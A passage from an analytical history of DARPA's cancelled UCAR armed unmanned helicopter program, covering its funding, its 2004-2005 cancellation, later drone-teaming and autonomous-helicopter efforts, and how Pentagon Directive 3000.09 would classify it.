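The October flight was the RMAX's first autonomous one, so the August flights can't have been autonomous, although the company presented them as a demonstration of UCAR's "autonomous vehicle management system". Eight minutes is less than half a percent of the 35 hours. The flight showed that the software could control a real helicopter in the air, and Northrop Grumman reported that the RMAX responded as predicted. The company reported no tests of avoiding wires or hills, the hard part of flying low. In the next phase it planned to fly three RMAX helicopters with crewed helicopters, which would have been the first flight test of the teamwork central to the program.

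Nearly all of these results come from the two companies, which were competing for the Phase III contract and so had a strong incentive to publish successes.

### The Army withdraws, February 2004 to January 2005

In February 2004 the Army canceled the Comanche, one of the two helicopters that UCAR was supposed to fly with, and planned to spend the money on other Army aviation. Bolten, the White House budget director, recommended a budget amendment that cut Army research and development by a net $1.17 billion. The amendment also moved $60.4 million to several smaller projects, including a replacement for the Kiowa Warrior and payloads for unmanned aircraft.

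UCAR continued after the Army cancelled the Comanche. In April 2004, Lockheed Martin won a $7.8 million contract for software to help Army aircraft respond to threats, with plans to install it in UCAR and the Apache by 2007 (Lockheed Martin, 2004). In May, StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2004) reported that the Army wanted up to four UCARs to work with each Apache.

The trouble became public that summer, when the Army began to reconsider all its unmanned aircraft programs. The two companies submitted their Phase III proposals in August, but the Army had not provided its share of the roughly $160 million that the phase was expected to cost. "Money is the issue," Woodbury told Warwick in September, adding that DARPA itself was committed to Phase III. The choice of a winner was postponed from the autumn to December and then to early 2005. DARPA kept Northrop Grumman at work with a $1.5 million extension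 of its Phase II contract.

The Army did not reverse its decision to withdraw. An industry source told Aviation Week that DARPA had given up on Phase III because it could not get more money from the Army (*DARPA cancels third phase of UCAR program*).

Some sources date the end of UCAR to 2004 and others to 2005. On December 22, 2004, Northrop Grumman was still saying that DARPA would pick a winner early in the new year. *Darpa Losing Control of Killer Drones* reported the cancellation on January 5, 2005, so DARPA probably made the decision at the very end of 2004. Budget documents confirmed the cancellation in February 2005, which helps explain the later date.

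### What the budgets show

The Army began withholding money well before the cancellation. The table shows UCAR's funding in millions of dollars. The government's fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2005 began in October 2004.

| Fiscal year | Army plan, February 2004 | Army, as of February 2005 | DARPA, as of February 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 14.0 | 4.2 | 35.4 |
| 2005 | 20.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
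| 2006 | No figure | 0 | 0 |

The U.S. Army plan called for an equal split, but the Army paid only about 11 percent of the total in fiscal 2004. Its share would have been 28 percent if it had spent the full $14.0 million. The equal split may have applied to the whole eight years, with the Army paying more later. In that case, DARPA paid most of the early costs, and the Army withdrew just as its larger payments were due.

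The U.S. Army's February 2005 document gives "higher priorities" as the reason for ending UCAR but does not name them. In fiscal 2004 the $9.8 million that UCAR lost left the Army's helicopter research project. In fiscal 2005 almost $18 million of UCAR's $20 million seems to have stayed there. The A-160 Hummingbird, a long-endurance unmanned helicopter for reconnaissance, got $7.8 million more than planned, a new study of a heavy transport aircraft got $8 million, and work on protecting helicopters from missiles and gunfire got $2 million.

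The Army made the larger cut in the following two years, taking about $81 million out of the plans for the same project. The earlier plans had the project growing quickly in those years, probably in large part to build and fly the UCAR demonstrators.

### Why the Army left

*Robo-Copter* attributed the Army's withdrawal to the war in Iraq, because insurgents were shooting at the Army's existing helicopters and UCAR was too far off to pay for in wartime. Even Northrop Grumman, which had a stake in the program, didn't expect UCAR to enter service until around 2012. The $81 million cut fits this explanation, although the Army did not say that the money went to the war. The fiscal 2005 budget fits it less well because it included a study of a future transport aircraft, which would not help anyone in Iraq soon either, so urgency can't have been the Army's only criterion.

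The Army's new plans for unmanned aircraft help explain why it withdrew. It still wanted armed ones, but it chose aircraft that it could have years earlier and that depended much less on unproven software. According to Trimble, it went ahead with the Extended-Range Multi-Purpose aircraft, a long-range armed drone with neither UCAR's stealth nor its autonomy. The two finalists were Northrop Grumman's Hunter II and General Atomics' Warrior, a version of the Predator. The Army also planned to buy an armed version of the Fire Scout by 2008.

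Warwick reported a third explanation, a concern that the Army did not want to be seen paying for another stealthy rotorcraft so soon after canceling the Comanche. This is plausible, and the aircraft the Army chose instead were not stealthy. But Warwick did not say who held the concern, and the Army kept planning for UCAR for months after canceling the Comanche. Embarrassment may have made UCAR easier to cut, but there is little evidence that it caused the cut.

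In principle, DARPA could have paid for Phase III without the Army's money. The phase's $160 million cost, spread over 30 months, comes to $64 million a year, about 2 percent of the $3.09 billion requested in DARPA's *Department of Defense Fiscal Year (FY) 2005 Budget Estimates* (2004). But DARPA would have had to cancel or shrink other projects to fund an aircraft whose intended buyer had just withdrawn. The DARPA budget of February 2005 mentions no technical failure.

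DARPA told Trimble that the program had "clearly demonstrated" that the capabilities it wanted were "within grasp". The simulations give this claim some support for planning and replanning as a team, but the published tests fall well short of supporting it for low flight among obstacles and for recognizing hidden targets. Even if the Army believed DARPA completely, it could still have preferred a Fire Scout in 2008 to a UCAR in 2012 or later.

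## What followed, and UCAR's place in the history of autonomous weapons

DARPA and the Army had wanted one aircraft that would carry weapons, take orders from a helicopter crew and fly itself close to the ground. After 2004 the Army, DARPA and several companies pursued these abilities in separate programs, some of them older than UCAR.

### Arming an unmanned helicopter

In mid-December 2004, about two weeks before the news of UCAR's cancellation, an unmanned helicopter called the Vigilante fired four unguided 2.75-inch rockets in a test at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The contractor SAIC ran the test for the Army's aviation technology directorate. According to SAIC's release, carried in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Vigilante UAV fires live rounds in demonstration* (2005), the control console was aboard a Huey helicopter flying in loose formation with the Vigilante. The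 Vigilante flew at 30 to 40 knots and 250 to 400 feet, and the rockets jolted it less than simulations had predicted.

SAIC called the test an aviation first because the controls were in another aircraft in flight. *Robo-Copters Get Mean*, a Military.com article from early 2005, claimed more broadly that no unmanned helicopter had fired such weapons before. That is true only if "such weapons" means rockets, because Lewis had reported a QH-50 firing a Hellfire missile almost three years earlier.

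Other unmanned helicopters fired weapons. Boeing had a $1.6 million Army grant to try missiles and a Gatling gun on an unmanned version of its Little Bird. DefenceTalk reported that in one test at Yuma, an operator at a ground station located a target and hit it with a Hellfire from several miles away. The Navy's Fire Scout launched two rockets at Yuma, according to NAVAIR's *Fire Scout UAV Successfully Fires Weapons*. Hambling (2009) described an Army project to put a .338-caliber rifle on a small unmanned helicopter, which an autopilot flew while a person aimed the rifle on a monitor.

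In the rifle project and the Little Bird test, a person searched or aimed, whereas UCAR's software was supposed to find the target and prepare the attack before involving anyone.

### Directing drones from a cockpit

Work on controlling drones from an Apache began before UCAR did. The NATO scale for this kind of control has five levels. At level 2 a crew receives a drone's video directly, at level 3 it also controls the camera, and at level 4 it also steers the drone. Level 5 adds takeoff and landing. In a 2001 demonstration an Apache crew apparently held level 4 control of a Hunter drone for 76 minutes, although McLaughlin was not completely certain that the figure came from that test.

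The Hunter Standoff Killer Team, which ran from 2000 to 2006, built on this work. In the original proposal, as Lopez described it, a commander in a flying Army command post would direct strikes using data from a Hunter or a radar plane, with links to eight Apaches. The war in Iraq delayed the program. FlightGlobal reported that the Army had sent its Hunters and most of its Apaches there, so the team had nothing to test with and considered using a Fire Scout instead.

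The team tested its network in 2005 with aircraft parked or taxiing at a Navy airfield in Maryland, according to NAVAIR's *Hunter Standoff Killer Team ACTD Success*. For the first time, an Army Black Hawk sent target data to Navy and Air Force fighters over Link 16, a military data network. The main trial followed in 2006 at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, where an Apache crew took level 4 control of a Hunter drone and used its laser to guide the Apache's Hellfire missiles to their targets.

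This gave a crew one of the benefits UCAR had promised, since the drone could mark a target that the Apache did not have to approach. But under level 4 control, someone in the cockpit steers a second aircraft. A crew using UCAR would have set an objective for four to eight aircraft, which would have steered themselves.

In June 2004, a different DARPA program tested a style of command closer to UCAR's. A weapons officer in an F-15 fighter gave mission-level commands in ordinary language to a T-33 jet standing in for a drone. Software on the T-33 turned each command into a mathematical problem and solved it to find a route. The test involved only one stand-in drone, though, and the jet did not have to avoid power lines as a low-flying helicopter would.

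The Army then built drone control into a new version of the Apache, which it renamed the AH-64E in 2012. In an operational test that spring at Fort Irwin, California, crews consistently received video from a Gray Eagle, a large armed drone descended from the Predator, but they had trouble establishing and keeping control of its sensor. The testers told the Army to find out why the datalink kept dropping.

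In 2018 DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, listed teaming among several deficient functions in a later version of the Apache, though the program had found fixes for most of the problems. After another operational test, DOT&E still judged that teaming had limited effectiveness, and linked this to the equipment, the aircraft's interfaces and how units used it. UCAR's designers had expected poor radio links and wanted aircraft that could carry on without them. The Apache's problems suggest that the designers were right about the links, but don't show that their solution would have worked.

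Demonstrations went better. The U.S. Army's *Aerial MUM-T reaches new heights at DPG* describes an Apache, a Gray Eagle and a smaller Shadow drone cooperating in a live missile firing in Utah. *Accelerating Drone Dominance with Rapid Test and Evaluation* (Barnett, 2026) presents a proof of concept in which an Apache in a hangar in Alabama took control of a Gray Eagle that had taken off in Utah, and the team marked a target and fired a missile. Control over that impressive distance depended entirely on the network.

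None of this is documented as coming from UCAR. The Hunter Standoff Killer Team program began before UCAR, and McLaughlin traces the new Apache's mission computers to the Manned/Unmanned Common Architecture Program, which the Army ran from 2003 to 2008. UCAR and the Apache trials probably had a common source, though, since both were to use software from earlier Army work on helping helicopter crews make decisions.

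### Helicopters that fly themselves

DARPA returned to autonomous helicopters with ALIAS, a program to add automation to existing aircraft instead of designing a new one. Sikorsky supplied the software, MATRIX. In 2022 a Black Hawk with this system flew with nobody aboard, the first Black Hawk to do so according to DARPA (2026). The system could handle a mission from preflight checks through landing and respond to simulated failures.

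In March 2026 DARPA announced that it had given the Army an experimental Black Hawk with MATRIX, which the Army will use as a flying laboratory. DARPA had also planned to end UCAR by giving the Army an aircraft, but that one was to be a prototype close enough to the final aircraft for the Army to begin full-scale development.

Sikorsky has since gone further with the U-Hawk, an older Black Hawk whose cockpit has been replaced with cargo doors and a ramp. Sikorsky built the prototype in ten months and, when it unveiled the aircraft in October 2025, expected a first flight in 2026, according to Army Technology (2025). An operator uses a tablet to give the aircraft a destination and a task, such as reconnaissance or moving cargo. The aircraft then starts its own engines, avoids obstacles and picks emergency landing sites. These are Sikorsky's descriptions, but they are based on up to 700 hours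 of flying with an earlier Black Hawk that could fly with or without pilots.

The U-Hawk is mainly a transport, although it can launch drones and other weapons from racks in its cabin. Ramsey Bentley of Sikorsky told Overt Defense (*AUSA 2025*, 2025) that it could accompany an Apache and send small drones ahead to scout, leaving the Apache to fire the missiles. UCAR was supposed to fly into danger itself, whereas the U-Hawk would stay back with the crewed Apache and send cheaper aircraft forward.

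UCAR and the U-Hawk are linked through Sikorsky, which worked on UCAR with two different teams and now belongs to Lockheed Martin, which led another. But DARPA's account of the U-Hawk's technology begins with ALIAS and does not mention UCAR. *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Changes the Game for the Army* (Hill, 2025), a statement by the head of the Lockheed Martin division that includes Sikorsky, does not mention it either. Engineers may well have carried lessons from UCAR to the U-Hawk, but no public document shows that they did.

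Northrop Grumman and others had expected UCAR to enter service in 2012 or 2015. More than a decade after those dates, the Army's autonomous Black Hawk is a test aircraft without UCAR's mission of hunting for targets. Smaller drones have come closer to that mission. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the goal as a drone that receives an objective, plans its own route, finds and identifies a target and chooses how to strike it, a description that would almost fit UCAR. CSIS judged that nobody had fielded such a system in full and that Russia's V2U drone had come closest, although the same analysis refers to Russia "fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine.

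Woodbury had hoped that a single helicopter crew could supervise four to eight UCARs, but a typical strike with one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, according to CSIS.

### How early UCAR was

Armed unmanned helicopters had existed for about forty years when UCAR began. The U.S. Navy flew the QH-50 from destroyers in the 1960s to attack submarines. Sailors steered it by radio to a point near the submarine and released a homing torpedo, which searched for the target by sound. The helicopter made no decisions about the attack, but the torpedo had a little of the independence people now associate with autonomous weapons.

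Weapons that choose their own targets are also older than UCAR. Israel's Harpy, in service by the 1990s, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then crashes into it. Its operators decide where and when to launch it, but nobody has to approve the particular radar it hits. The anti-tank submunition that the Army was fitting to its Hunters in 2002, which Lewis called autonomous, was also designed to find vehicles by itself after release.

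As planned, UCAR would therefore have had less independence than the Harpy in deciding whether to fire. The Harpy's task is much simpler, however, because a radar can be detected by its transmissions, and few civilian objects transmit in the same way. UCAR was to look for hidden vehicles and people on foot, which give off no such signal, and then return to be used again.

UCAR was early mainly in its plans for teamwork. Few armed aircraft programs before it had aimed to have a group divide up a mission, share what its members detected and replan after losing an aircraft. DARPA was also exploring group operations with unmanned jets, which, unlike UCAR, were flying at the time.

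### UCAR under Directive 3000.09

When DARPA was planning UCAR, the Pentagon had no general policy on autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued one in November 2012 as Directive 3000.09, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, identify and prioritize possible targets and show them to the operator, as long as the operator decides which to attack.

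UCAR as Woodbury described it closely fits the semi-autonomous definition, because a person would approve each shot. Without that approval, UCAR would be an autonomous weapon system, even with the same sensors, missiles and planning software. Its rating of 7 to 9 on the Pentagon's old ten-step scale would also stay the same.

The table shows how the 2023 directive would apply to several ways of operating a UCAR. "Senior review" means approval by three top Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding.

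| How UCAR would get permission to fire | Type of weapon system | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each target, and no other mode exists | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A person picks specific targets before the mission | Semi-autonomous | No |
| UCAR picks targets while a person watches and can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
| UCAR picks targets with nobody watching | Autonomous | Yes |
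| Commanders can switch the need for approval on or off | Both modes | Yes |

The last row matters because in the Lockheed Martin patent, the need for permission depends on the rules of engagement. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior review for a system with both modes. UCAR would have needed that review if the company had built it that way, even if every commander left the approval step switched on.

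The patent's list of authorized targets is harder to classify. A commander who listed three particular rocket launchers would have selected the targets. But if the entry were "any rocket launcher in this valley", the software would determine which objects qualified, and the weapon would look much more autonomous. The definition is unclear about how specific a "specific target group" has to be.

The exception for defensive uses would not have helped UCAR much. It covers, among other things, supervised systems that defend unmanned vehicles against "materiel targets", meaning equipment, not people. A UCAR shooting back at an air-defense vehicle might qualify, but not one shooting at a soldier with a shoulder-fired missile or searching a valley for launchers.

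The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean careful judgment before a mission instead of during it. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, the Pentagon said no weapon had needed the senior review. The directive classifies a system by how it works, not by how well people use it. A UCAR would still be semi-autonomous if a tired reviewer approved every picture within seconds, though the directive does require controls and displays that let operators make informed decisions.

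UCAR's managers did not say publicly what the aircraft should do if it asked for permission to attack and got no reply. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) settles this by barring an unmanned aircraft with semi-autonomous weapons from attacking targets that no operator has selected if it loses its link. Under this rule, a UCAR behind a hill with no signal would have had to hold its fire, which would have made it less useful in the terrain it was designed for. Military planners would therefore have had a practical reason to remove the approval step, as well as the technical ability to do so.

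On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. A Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons that summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

CSIS wants the new definition to cover the software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. UCAR shows why this might matter. One UCAR could find a target, the team's software could assign the attack, and a different aircraft could fire the missile, so examining only the firing aircraft would miss where the choice was made. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* is more cautious and argues for tightening the existing terms, which people often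 confuse. Under either approach, a person's approval of each target would keep UCAR in the semi-autonomous category.

### UCAR in later writing

Reporters in 2004 and 2005 tended to describe UCAR as a machine that would hunt and kill with little human involvement. McLaughlin's 2013 survey instead presents it as one of thirteen programs on teaming crewed and unmanned aircraft. Its short entry notes that people would assign tasks and authorize weapon use, and reports that component tests had reached technology readiness level 4 in all four areas DARPA thought critical: teamwork, low flight, target recognition, and affordability and survivability. The survey does not discuss whether UCAR would have counted as an autonomous weapon.

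UCAR's standing in the wider debate over autonomous weapons is harder to judge. CSIS describes a very similar drone as the future of warfare without mentioning UCAR, but its analysis is about Ukraine and current policy, so CSIS had little reason to go back to 2002.
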